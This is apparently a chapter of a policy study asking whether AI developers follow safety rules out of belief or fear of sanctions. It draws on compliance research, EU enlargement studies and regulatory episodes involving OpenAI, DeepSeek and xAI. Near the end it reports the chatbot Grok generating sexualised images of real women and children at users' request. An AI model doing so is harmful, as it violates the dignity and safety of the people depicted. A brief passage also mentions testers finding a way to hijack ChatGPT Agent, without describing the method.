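Researchers who measured several motives in the same businesses have usually found more than one. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, surveyed Danish farmers about agricultural and environmental rules. They compared calculated motives, such as fear of fines, with a sense of duty and with social motives, such as wanting the approval of others. Duty and social motives affected compliance about as much as calculation did. Knowing the rules also mattered a great deal, and none of these motives explains that effect, since a farmer can break a rule because he has never heard of it.

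Farmers often run their own businesses, so we may learn little from their motives about a company with thousands of staff. *Mixed Motives* (Nielsen and Parker, 2012) used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law, and found that most had economic, social and normative motives at once. Both studies relied on self-reports, however, and few managers are likely to tell a researcher that they obey the law only when they expect to be caught breaking it.

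In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) compared managers' attitudes with actual pollution at 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Over about three decades, stricter regulation and political pressure had greatly reduced the mills' pollution and made their performance more alike. Regulation did not explain the remaining differences. Pressure from local communities and activists and managers' commitment to environmental protection each explained part of them, but economic pressure limited how much even committed managers spent beyond what the law required.

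This is probably the most useful of the three studies for AI, because it examined the conduct of a small number of large firms. It suggests that law may set the general level of safety work while norms explain why some companies do more. But the mills had known for decades how to measure their pollution, whereas AI developers have no equally settled way to measure how dangerous a model is.

### How norms could enter AI companies

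Founders can bring norms to a new company. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. No regulator had required this. If the company's account is accurate, it is fairly good evidence that a norm affected a commercial decision. It is not evidence of social learning, because the founders already held these views when they started the company.

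OpenAI's history shows that a stated mission may achieve little when it conflicts with other interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and a non-profit board was supposed to protect the mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and his colleagues, most of the staff threatened to follow, and Altman returned within days. The episode is limited evidence about safety, because the board accused Altman of lacking candour and did not cite a safety dispute. But it showed that the board, which was formally responsible for the mission, could not enforce its decision.

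Safety staff can argue for a norm inside the company every day, which gives them more contact with managers than any regulator has, but their influence depends on the resources those managers give them. OpenAI publicly adopted a safety norm in 2023 when it promised its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

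Joint testing with government institutes has the best documented effect on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US government's AI testing centre had found a way for attackers to take control of its ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The testing clearly changed OpenAI's behaviour, but it may not have changed the company's goals, because any company would want to know that attackers could hijack its product. There would be stronger evidence of social learning if a developer accepted a delay that hurt its business after testers argued for it, when neither its customers nor the law required one.

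Developers also meet through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share information about safety and develop common practices. The Forum satisfies several of Checkel's conditions for persuasion, because its members regard one another as peers and can talk in private. Its publications describe the practices members agree on but not what each company thought beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the meetings persuaded anyone or only made it easier for companies to copy each other.

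During the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, independent experts held separate workshops for companies that provide models. The companies may have influenced the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, before the drafting began, and the Code's safety chapter calls for companies to have one. A company that agrees to such a rule may only be agreeing to its own policy. Regulators who start from companies' policies are also more likely to write rules that the companies find easy to meet.

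### When sanctions support or weaken norms

Beliefs and sanctions affect each other, so a single case may support both explanations. In *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges*, Zürn and Checkel (2005) therefore interpret a set of European case studies twice, once assuming that actors calculate and once assuming that they learn norms.

Sanctions can help a company that already wants to comply. Suppose a developer's managers think they should delay a model until it passes a safety test but fear that a rival will release first. If they believe the regulator will stop the rival too, they can wait without that fear. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) found signs of this in a survey of 233 American firms. About 63% said they had taken steps to improve compliance after hearing about penalties against others. Most firms were already complying,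 and the researchers concluded that such news mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that compliance was not foolish.

When enforcement weakens, some companies that believe in a rule may stop following it because they no longer trust their rivals to do so. A fall in compliance is therefore less reliable evidence that companies only feared the sanctions.

Compliance can also become a habit. A developer that tests every model for a few years will have software that runs the tests, staff whose careers depend on them and new recruits who have never seen a release without them. It may then keep testing even if nobody has thought about whether the tests are right. Such a habit would survive the end of a sanction more easily than it would survive a crisis that forced managers to justify the cost.

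Sanctions may reduce willingness to comply, an effect economists call crowding out. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel for 20 weeks. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled in those centres and stayed at the higher level after the fine ended. Parents seem to have begun treating lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

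In psychology, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task were less inclined to continue it once the reward stopped. Praise had the opposite effect. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) offers one explanation: a person may take a large reward as a sign that the task is unpleasant, so the reward increases effort at first but makes the task less attractive later.

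There is less evidence about companies. Makkai and Braithwaite found in their 1994 study of Australian nursing homes that the threat of sanctions improved compliance among calmer managers but worsened it among more emotional ones. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found no general slump in new EU members' compliance with single-market law once they had joined and membership was no longer an incentive, which is some evidence against crowding out.

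In an AI company, crowding out might happen if lawyers took over decisions from safety researchers and asked what a breach would cost instead of whether a model was safe. A small fine seems more likely to have this effect than a threat to withdraw market access, because a developer can't pay to stay in a market that has excluded it.

### Whether commercial pressure defeats norms

Sincere beliefs may make little difference if a company can't afford to act on them. Training frontier models is so expensive that only large technology companies and investors can finance it, and they expect a return. A developer that repeatedly gives up profit for safety will find it harder to raise money and buy computing power, so it will fall behind and a less scrupulous company will replace it. On this argument, only companies that act to maximise profit stay at the frontier.

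Corporate structures and safety frameworks offer little protection, because a company's leaders can usually change them. If a framework becomes too expensive, no outside authority can make the company keep it unless a law requires it. Meta operated without a framework until February 2025 and suffered no obvious commercial harm. A developer with no interest in safety might still publish one, since doing so could reduce the demand for regulation.

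The argument is strongest for safeguards that would make a developer lose its place at the frontier, and weaker for less burdensome ones. Customers want reliable products, so safety is often profitable, and a developer with plenty of money can spend some of it on tests that bring no return. Investors also can't easily tell which safeguards are worth the money, so managers have some discretion. Skilled researchers are scarce too, and a company may need to satisfy those who care about safety in order to keep them.

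The evidence from pulp mills suggests the same limits. The mills competed with each other and economic pressure restricted what they spent, but their managers' attitudes still affected how much they polluted. Frontier developers probably face stronger pressure than the mills did, because a delay of a few months matters more in AI than in papermaking. Norms are therefore likely to have more effect on how carefully a developer tests a model than on whether it gives up a lead over its rivals.

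### What to look for if norms explain compliance

A developer that has internalised a norm should keep following it after the condition ends and where no authority can check. It should also apply the norm to conduct the law doesn't cover. It might, for example, test models that it uses only inside the company. Developers with similar sales in Europe should behave differently if their managers hold different beliefs. If founders or recruits brought the norm with them, those differences should have existed before the law.

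If social learning produces compliance, managers should first meet and argue with people who hold the norm, then give new reasons for their decisions, and only then change what the company does in a way that puts it at some disadvantage. They should also give much the same reasons in private as in public, which Checkel used as a sign of real persuasion. Managers who were only copying a rival would have few reasons to give, and their practice should change when the rival's does.

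If people comply only because their role calls for it, their compliance is likely to last only as long as the role, so a reorganisation or a new chief executive could end it even if the law stayed the same. If they believe in the norm, some are likely to resist such a change by objecting internally or resigning. And if fines crowd out developers' willingness to work on safety, developers are likely to put less effort into safety work that the law doesn't cover once the fines begin, even while carefully meeting their legal duties.

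## How the two explanations can be told apart

When a developer hands over its test results on time under a law backed by fines, both explanations fit. A statement by the company that it believes in testing doesn't help much, since it is easy to make and pleases regulators, customers and staff whether or not it is sincere. Having more observations of the same kind doesn't help tell the explanations apart, because ten years of punctual reports under the same law would fit both as well as one year does.

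An observation helps tell the two explanations apart only if it is more likely under one than under the other. At least six situations should produce such observations.

| Situation | If incentives explain compliance | If norms explain compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A government removes the sanction or reward | Developers drop whatever costs more than it brings in | They mostly carry on |
| A reward or threat conflicts with the norm | They do what pays | Some refuse and accept the loss |
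| Outsiders can't observe the conduct | They make less effort than where an authority can check | They make about the same effort |
| The law sets only a minimum | They stop at the minimum | Some do more at their own expense |
| The rule applies in one market only | They follow it elsewhere if that is cheaper | They follow it elsewhere even if it costs more |
| The rule and the sanction start on different dates | Their conduct changes with the sanction | It changes with the rule, or once managers accept the reasons for it |

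Each of these tests has a confounder, meaning something else that could produce the same result.

When a sanction ends, a developer may keep complying because it has already paid for testing software and staff training and would save very little by stopping. It may also expect the next government to bring the sanction back. Continued compliance is therefore better evidence of a norm if the practice is expensive to continue and nobody expects a new law.

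A conflict between incentive and norm is usually more revealing, because the developer has to give something up to follow the norm. For example, a developer might decline a large government contract that requires it to remove a safeguard. The main confounder is reputation. Refusing may win over other customers and help the company recruit researchers, and these gains could be worth more than the contract. The company may also expect the government to back down. The relevant evidence is therefore what managers thought they would lose when they decided, even if the refusal later turned out to be profitable.

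Conduct that regulators can't observe is usually hidden from researchers too. Researchers learn of it later, from a leak, a lawsuit or an inspection, and a company that foresaw this would have behaved as if someone were watching. Behavior driven by fear of exposure can therefore look like behavior driven by a norm. Companies also do some unobserved safety work for their own benefit. For example, a developer protects its model's weights from thieves whether or not anyone checks, because the weights are among its most valuable property.

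A developer that does more than the law requires may be preparing for a stricter law, trying to persuade legislators that they don't need one, or leaving itself a margin because the legal standard is vague. These motives would less easily explain costly work on a danger that no legislature is considering.

If a developer follows European rules in countries that don't have them, the most likely confounder is the cost of running two versions. Researchers should therefore look at safeguards that a company can switch off cheaply in one country. Even then, a company that switches one off may be following a different norm, such as respecting each country's law.

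When compliance takes time to prepare, its timing is weak evidence of a company's motives. This applies to testing done in the year before the AI Act's fines began. The timing is better evidence for duties that need little preparation, such as notifying the Commission of a model, because a company that feared only the fines could have left those until the last month.

### Persuasion and membership conditions compared

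Judith Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* shows how to separate the effects of persuasion and incentives when outsiders don't always use both. She studied laws on Russian-speaking minorities in Latvia and Estonia and Hungarian minorities in Slovakia and Romania in the 1990s. The EU and the Council of Europe sometimes made membership depend on a change in the law, and at other times relied on visits, advice and public criticism. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) also relied on these methods, as it had already admitted all four countries and so had no membership to offer.

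Four countries are too few for statistical analysis, so Kelley divided them by issue and by the government in office, which gave her 64 cases. She tracked legislation from 1991 to 1999, interviewed 76 people, and rated whether each outcome was compatible with international standards.

| What the organisations did | Cases | Compatible | Partly compatible | Not compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion with membership conditions | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
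| Persuasion alone | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Neither | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Persuasion alone worked little better than doing nothing. Kelley then used a statistical model to account for domestic opposition. Where opposition was strong, the estimated chance of a compatible law was 57% if the organisations used both methods and 3% if they used only persuasion. Where opposition was weak, the estimated chance with persuasion alone was 74%, although that estimate rests on five cases or fewer.

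The organisations never set conditions without also trying to persuade, so the figures can't show whether conditions would have worked alone. Persuasion might also work slowly. If it changed minds under one government and the organisations set conditions under the next, the figures would make the conditions look like the cause. Kelley replied that in several cases persuasion had gone on for years without result until the organisations added conditions.

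She also drew evidence from the timing of particular decisions. The OSCE had pressed Estonia for years to let stateless children become citizens, but the government drafted an amendment only after the European Commission raised the matter in a 1997 report on Estonia's readiness for membership. Compromises then tended to come shortly before EU meetings and reports. In Slovakia, a few members of the governing coalition broke with their party on the third vote on a harsh change to the penal code, even though the bill had become milder. Only months had passed since the previous vote, and almost nobody had tried to persuade them in the meantime, so a change of belief is an unlikely explanation. The EU's upcoming assessment of Slovakia's application is a more likely one.

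Politicians also rarely defended the new laws as morally right. This is weaker evidence, because a politician who privately agrees with an unpopular law may still prefer to blame foreigners for it. Similarly, a chief executive who privately agrees with a safety condition could still blame the regulator when speaking to investors.

None of the governments reversed the changes during the study, but Kelley did not take this as strong evidence that they had internalised the norms. Laws are hard to repeal quickly, and a reversal would have damaged the governments' reputations while international organisations were watching. All four countries had also yet to join the EU, so their main incentive to keep the laws remained.

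Kelley compared what the organisations did, which is not quite the same as comparing why governments responded. She counted public shaming as persuasion, so a government that gave in to protect its reputation would count as a success for persuasion even if its beliefs had not changed. She therefore limited her conclusions to behaviour.

Researchers could similarly compare how AI companies respond to duties backed by fines and to safety practices that governments only recommend. But developers will probably accept the recommendations that match what they already do, which would make persuasion look more effective than it was. Researchers would also lack records like the parliamentary debates and party documents that Kelley could draw on, because companies publish nothing comparable about their decisions.

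### Compliance after the reward

*After conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) found that in the first four years after accession, when the EU could no longer refuse them membership, virtually all the new members already complied better with EU law than virtually all the old members.

In the conference paper *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union*, Sedelmeier (2009) tested two ways to reconcile this with the incentives explanation. One possibility was that the new members kept the laws they had already gone to the trouble of adopting but neglected those that came due after they joined. If so, the newer laws should have made up a larger share of the new members' infringements than of the old members', but they made up about 48% in both groups.

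Another possible reason for compliance was a temporary clause in the accession treaty, which allowed the Commission to act against serious breaches of single-market rules until May 2007. If the new members had complied because they feared this clause, their infringements should have risen once it expired. Instead, the eight post-communist countries that joined in 2004 received about a fifth fewer formal warnings a year in 2007–2009 than in 2005–2006. Warnings to the old members fell by about two fifths, so the new members' lead in compliance narrowed, but this was not the decline that the incentives explanation would predict.

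Sedelmeier offered a norms explanation, suggesting that years of progress reports had taught the candidates to see compliance as what good members do. He had also suggested in 2008 that the new members were easier to shame and had invested in their capacity to make laws. Fear of shame is a mild external incentive, and a country with well-trained officials may comply simply because compliance has become easy. Continued compliance is therefore not enough to tell these explanations apart.

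Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, used the Commission's formal warnings from 1978 to 2015 to study compliance across all four rounds of EU enlargement. They compared each group of newcomers with the older members in the same years, so that changes in the amount of EU law or in the Commission's habits would affect both groups. Newcomers complied better in every round except the one that brought in Greece, Spain and Portugal in the 1980s. The eastern European countries were poorer still and had similarly weak administrations, but the EU had made them meet detailed conditions before they joined. Börzel and Sedelmeier conclude that these conditions explain the eastern countries' better record.

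If they are right, an incentive can produce compliance that continues after the incentive ends, whether through belief or habit. But the warnings cover only the breaches the Commission knows about. This is a greater problem for AI because fewer outsiders can notice a breach and complain.

Democracy and the quality of government are a harder test than single-market law because the EU has weaker sanctions in those areas. In *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), Levitz and Pop-Eleches compared 28 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2007. They measured yearly changes in ratings of democracy, corruption and the rule of law before and after accession, controlling for differences in history and earlier progress. Reform in the new members slowed after accession, but they found no systematic reversal.

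Part of the good record may come from the ratings themselves. In the year they joined, almost all the new members received a better democracy score from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Levitz and Pop-Eleches could see no reason for this except that the countries had joined. An AI company might likewise gain a reputation for safety by signing a code, and a study that relied on reputation would count the signature as an improvement in conduct.

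The two researchers offered both kinds of explanation for the lack of a reversal. New members depended on EU funds and trade, which gave their governments a material reason to comply. Their citizens also travelled and worked in western Europe, and officials spoke of peer pressure within the EU "club". Countries whose citizens travelled abroad more made faster progress against corruption, possibly because those citizens came to expect more of their governments. A 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians suggests this, since those with more experience of the West were less satisfied with their government's efforts against corruption. But politicians who acted because of pressure from these voters would still be responding to an incentive.

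Bulgaria and Romania allow a rough check on the role of money, because their accession treaties let the EU freeze funds if they governed badly. Levitz and Pop-Eleches found in *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* that the two countries' progress did not differ significantly from that of neighbours who had joined earlier. The extra threat may have done little, or it may have held back a decline in two countries that had started with worse problems.

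Schimmelfennig (2005) argued in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* that lasting compliance need not involve any change of belief. On this view, governments keep complying as long as the benefits outweigh the political disadvantages at home, and a long period of rewards reinforces the behaviour. Conditions failed to produce lasting compliance in countries whose regimes rejected liberal norms, because the disadvantages of complying would have been too great for those regimes. Similarly, a developer could keep its safeguards for years, then drop them when a new competitor made them no longer worth keeping.

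Later events were less favourable to the norms explanation. Research published on an LSE blog (2020) found that most of the new members in central and eastern Europe had reversed anti-corruption policies since the mid-2000s. Protection of minorities lasted better because opposition parties that favoured it kept pressing governments. *The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries* examined indicators for 18 countries and found democratic decline in Hungary and Poland, but much less in most other members. A study that ended in 2007 could hardly have found all this, and researchers who judge a developer a year or two after a sanction ends could also miss later reversals.

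The record on minorities also suggests a possibility between the two explanations. A practice can survive because an organised group inside a country wants it, even if the government has never accepted the norm. A safety team with enough influence could keep a practice going inside an AI company in the same way.

### Weighing evidence with probabilities

Bayes' theorem gives a way to state how far an observation should change one's mind. It needs a prior, the probability one gives each explanation beforehand, and two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the observation under each explanation. If the two explanations are the only candidates and equally probable to start with, the theorem reduces to:

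probability of norms = likelihood under norms ÷ (likelihood under norms + likelihood under incentives)

The likelihoods in the table are invented. Each row starts again from even odds.

| Observation | Likelihood under norms | Likelihood under incentives | Probability of norms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer complies after a government blocks its product | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| It keeps complying after a sanction ends | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
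| It refuses a conflicting demand at a high cost | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Compliance after a block hardly changes the probability that a developer is acting on norms, because almost any developer that wanted its customers back would comply. A costly refusal changes it most. In this example, a developer that held the norm would refuse only 40% of the time, but that is four times as often as a developer responding to incentives would, and this ratio determines how much the probability changes.

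The opposite outcomes lower the probability of the norms explanation. If the developer gives in to the demand, which has a likelihood of 0.6 under the norms explanation and 0.9 under the other, the probability falls to 0.40. If the developer stops complying after the sanction ends, it falls to 0.29. A researcher who collected only refusals and cases of persistence would therefore overestimate the importance of norms.

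If one developer did all three things in the table, and the observations were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 6.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.87. But the observations may well not be independent. A company might both keep its tests and refuse the demand because it values its reputation with safety-minded customers, and multiplying would then count that reason twice.

The answer also depends heavily on the likelihoods chosen. If testing is so cheap to continue that a developer acting on incentives would persist 70% of the time instead of 50%, persistence raises the probability of norms only to 0.53. If the publicity from a refusal is so valuable that such a developer would refuse 30% of the time instead of 10%, a refusal raises it to 0.57. With both changes, the same three observations together give 0.62 instead of 0.87.

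The confounders matter because they change how likely the developer's conduct would be if incentives explained it. Two people who disagree about a developer may agree on everything it did but not on how much the refusal cost it. An estimate of the lost revenue might bring them closer than another example of good conduct would.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who first gave the norms explanation a 20% chance would raise it to 50% after the costly refusal, while someone who started at 50% would raise it to 80%.

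The two explanations also do not cover every possibility. Suppose habit is a third explanation, initially as probable as each of the others, and a developer acting from habit would persist 80% of the time. Persistence would then raise the probability of norms from 33% to only 38%, because it is equally likely under habit and norms.

To choose these numbers, a researcher has to state how surprising an observation would be under each explanation, though the numbers can't prove anything about AI companies. It is best to write the likelihoods down before looking at what the developer did, because after a refusal it is easy to decide that the developer must have had little to lose.

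### Few companies and few events

There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and governments have seldom blocked a model or withdrawn a safety condition. Suppose a government blocks one of twelve developers, which then improves its safeguards more than any of the other eleven. If each developer was equally likely to be blocked and the block had no effect, the chance of this result would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. Researchers usually require a chance below 5%, so even the strongest possible result from one block would not meet that threshold. If a government blocked two developers and they improved more than all the others, the chance would be 1 in 66, or 1.5%. But governments don't choose developers at random, and one with unusually weak safeguards may be more likely to face a block and more able to improve.

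Researchers could create more cases by counting each developer's response to each duty separately, much as Kelley divided countries into several cases. Twelve developers and ten duties would give 120 cases. These would contain less information than 120 separate companies, because the same executives may decide how their company meets all ten duties. Even with 64 cases, Kelley had too few to test whether the effect of conditions varied with the strength of domestic opposition.

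Developers may also have helped to shape the rules they follow, as with the Code of Practice, and complying with a rule based on their own policies shows neither fear nor a new belief. Research on EU accession faced a similar problem, because the EU chose as candidates the countries most likely to succeed. When Levitz and Pop-Eleches allowed for this, the apparent effect of membership conditions on reform became much weaker. Their statistical method requires a factor that influenced which countries became candidates but didn't otherwise influence reform. It is hard to think of a similar factor that affects an AI developer's conduct only through the rules it faces.

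A company may have several motives at once, so it makes more sense for researchers to ask why it made a particular decision than what it believes as a whole. Internal documents may show who argued for the decision and who could have stopped it.

Some statistical designs remain possible. Qualitative comparative analysis identifies combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome, and allows for several combinations leading to the same one. Sedelmeier applied it to 25 EU states and found that new members usually complied if they had little voting power, weak administrations and governments that supported European integration. To explain the surprising link between weak administrations and good compliance, he suggested that these countries had built special units for EU law, which general measures of administration missed. The method would be harder to use on AI companies, because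 four conditions, each present or absent, already give 16 combinations, more than there are developers.

Comparisons over time look more promising, because each developer releases several models. A researcher could record how many dangerous-capability tests each model went through and how long before release the company finished them, then check whether these figures changed when a rule or sanction began. Testing methods improve anyway, so the change would have to stand out from the earlier trend.

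Comparing safety work that the law covers with safety work it doesn't, within the same company, would be better still. Suppose that after fines begin, a developer spends 30% more on tests the law covers and 10% more on other safety work. The difference of 20 percentage points estimates the effect of the fines, since a new chief executive or a good year for sales should have affected both kinds of work. A large difference would favour the incentives explanation. The estimate fails if the company moved staff from the uncovered work to the covered work, because the fines would then have affected both.

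## What developers did when governments cut off access

Governments have rarely cut an AI developer off from its customers, so most of the evidence about how developers respond comes from a few episodes between 2023 and 2026. Italy, three South-East Asian countries and the US Commerce Department each wanted more safeguards, and the developer made changes and regained access to its customers. But Anthropic refused when the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

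### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, potentially including 440 people in Italy. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

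The authority had four objections, according to its final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had not told people that it used their data for training, and it had shown no legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13. Apart from the point about children, the objections concerned privacy rather than dangerous capabilities, and most were fairly easy to meet.

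OpenAI itself blocked Italians from using ChatGPT and told the authority it was willing to cooperate, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The order did not mention blocking ChatGPT, but OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

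The month-long block cut OpenAI off from 1.8 million monthly users in Italy but probably cost it only a few hundred thousand euros. When the Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, a spokesperson complained that the fine was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). That puts its Italian revenue at a little over €750,000, presumably for the four months between ChatGPT's launch and the order.

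The rest of Europe was worth much more to OpenAI than Italy, and OpenAI evidently planned to stay there, since it had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order. It had good reason to fear that other countries would follow Italy. The same data-protection law, the GDPR, applies throughout the EU, and on 13 April the EU's data-protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

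On 3 April OpenAI asked for a meeting, and its managers met the Garante by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023). It would suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April; the other two had later deadlines. The table groups the conditions by subject.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did | Where it applied |
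|---|---|---|
| A notice about training data for users and non-users, with a link that people could read before signing up | Published the notice and linked it from the home, log-in and sign-up pages | Europe, and partly beyond |
| A way to object to the use of personal data in training | Provided online forms | Europe, though the Garante required this only for people connecting from Italy |
| Correction of false personal data or, if that was impossible, erasure | Offered erasure and said it was still researching correction | Europe, though again required only for Italy |
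| A legal basis for training on users' data other than their contract with OpenAI | Chose "legitimate interest" instead of consent | OpenAI's privacy policy |
| An age gate, based on the age that users declared | Excluded children under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed | Italy at least |
| Verification of users' ages by 30 September | Hired Yoti, a company that checks ages | Italy only |
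| An information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, agreed with the Garante | Ran an interview and notices in newspapers and proposed a video | Italy |

OpenAI restored access on 28 April, 29 days after the order and two days before the deadline.

OpenAI had not done everything the conditions asked for. The Garante's English press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), said that users from Italy would have to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI let younger teenagers in if they said a parent had agreed. The authority accepted this and later counted the age gate in the company's favour. OpenAI also chose legitimate interest, the less disruptive of the two legal bases on offer. This let it keep training on conversations unless a user objected, whereas consent would have required it to ask everyone first.

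The block probably did not cause all the changes either. OpenAI told the Garante that it had begun documenting its legal basis in January 2023, created a form in February for objecting to training, and mentioned legitimate interest in its privacy policy on 14 March. The authority was not persuaded that OpenAI had settled on a legal basis before it began training, and noted that one document OpenAI submitted was undated. Three days before access returned, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said the setting came from months of earlier work, not from the Italian ban. If OpenAI's account is right, the block mainly made it finish work it had already started.

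The geographic reach of OpenAI's changes fits the external-incentives explanation fairly well. A notice or an online form costs little to offer to more people, and OpenAI offered both across Europe. ANSA (2023) quoted the authority as saying that some of the information also reached people outside Europe. Checking ages, by contrast, costs money and puts off customers. OpenAI's risk assessment covered an age-verification system only for users in Italy, even though children used ChatGPT everywhere. If OpenAI had come to see age checks as a duty to children, it would have had reason to introduce them more widely. However, Europe had no agreed standard for checking ages, and OpenAI may have thought that asking every user for a selfie or an identity document would create its own privacy problem.

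### What happened after access returned

Two conditions fell due after OpenAI had its Italian customers back, and it handled them very differently. They are a rough test of how OpenAI behaved once the main threat had receded.

OpenAI kept to the timetable for age verification set by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. It sent the Garante a list of possible methods on 31 May, as required, and announced on 29 September, a day before the deadline, that it had chosen Yoti as its provider. After a short trial, it settled on three methods: estimating the user's age from a selfie, scanning an identity document, and authorising a small amount on a credit card.

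OpenAI's information campaign did not satisfy the Garante. On 15 May OpenAI told the regulator that it had met the condition through an interview with Murati in *La Repubblica*, notices in two newspapers and a page on its website. It also proposed an educational video that the Garante would help to publish. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, which the Garante still thought unlikely to reach enough people. In its defence, OpenAI said that it had had little more than a month, few staff with relevant experience and no budget set aside, and that at worst it had misread the order.

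Reduced pressure after the block was lifted does not explain this well, because it does not account for the age checks, and the Garante could have reimposed the block over either condition. The campaign requirement was also vaguer. OpenAI could tell whether it had an age-verification system, but had to guess how much advertising the Garante would consider enough. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that unclear conditions lead to half-measures in EU candidate countries, and the same may have happened here.

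In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 worldwide turnover. Of this, €9 million was for failings on transparency, legal basis and age checks before the block, €5.68 million related to the campaign, and €320,000 was for failing to report the March data leak to the Garante. The authority also ordered a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI challenged the fine and the new campaign in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds. The Irish data-protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024. The court held that from then on the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, even for violations that had already ended. Legal scholars quoted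 in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The block produced changes within a month, while the fine took 19 months to arrive and was no longer in force 16 months later. A developer that weighs expected losses would learn to take an immediate loss of access seriously and to contest fines. But OpenAI's lawsuit does not show that it rejected the norms behind the rules, since a company can believe in privacy and still think a fine excessive.

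Some of the changes outlasted the block. The Garante noted in 2024 that OpenAI had updated its privacy notice again in December 2023, including the part on training. But the GDPR still applied and other European authorities were watching, so the fact that OpenAI kept the notice is weak evidence of what it would have done without them.

### DeepSeek's different answer to Italy

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek how they handled personal data. According to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January restricted the processing of Italian users' data, as it had done with OpenAI.

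DeepSeek kept its service available rather than rushing to negotiate. Garante Privacy's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), noted that the website was still reachable and that registered users could still log in. Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, said that the companies were still providing the service while denying the authority's jurisdiction (Italpress' *DeepSeek, Scorza (Garante Privacy) “Regole valgono per tutti i Paesi”*).

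OpenAI and DeepSeek faced the same kind of order from the same authority under the same law, but they had different things to lose. Their different responses therefore don't necessarily show that OpenAI cared more about privacy. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and opening a European subsidiary, through which authorities could take action against it. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away and said it had no plans to be present in Italy, so the order could do it little harm if Italians could still use the website.

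A year later, DeepSeek was more cooperative with another Italian regulator. The competition authority, which also protects consumers, had opened an investigation in June 2025 because DeepSeek allegedly did not warn users clearly enough that it could produce false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 in return for binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'*, 2026). DeepSeek had argued that no developer knows how to eliminate such errors and that it was already taking reasonable care (GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*).

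DeepSeek's promise of clearer warnings makes it harder to say that the company simply rejected European rules. The promise was a small concession that did not require it to change how it trained its models or stored data, whereas the privacy case threatened to be more burdensome. DeepSeek's advisers may also have learned during the intervening year that denying jurisdiction did not stop an Italian authority from pursuing the company.

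### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or nearly undressed. Grok often produced the images and posted them publicly. Governments in several countries demanded that X and xAI prevent this.

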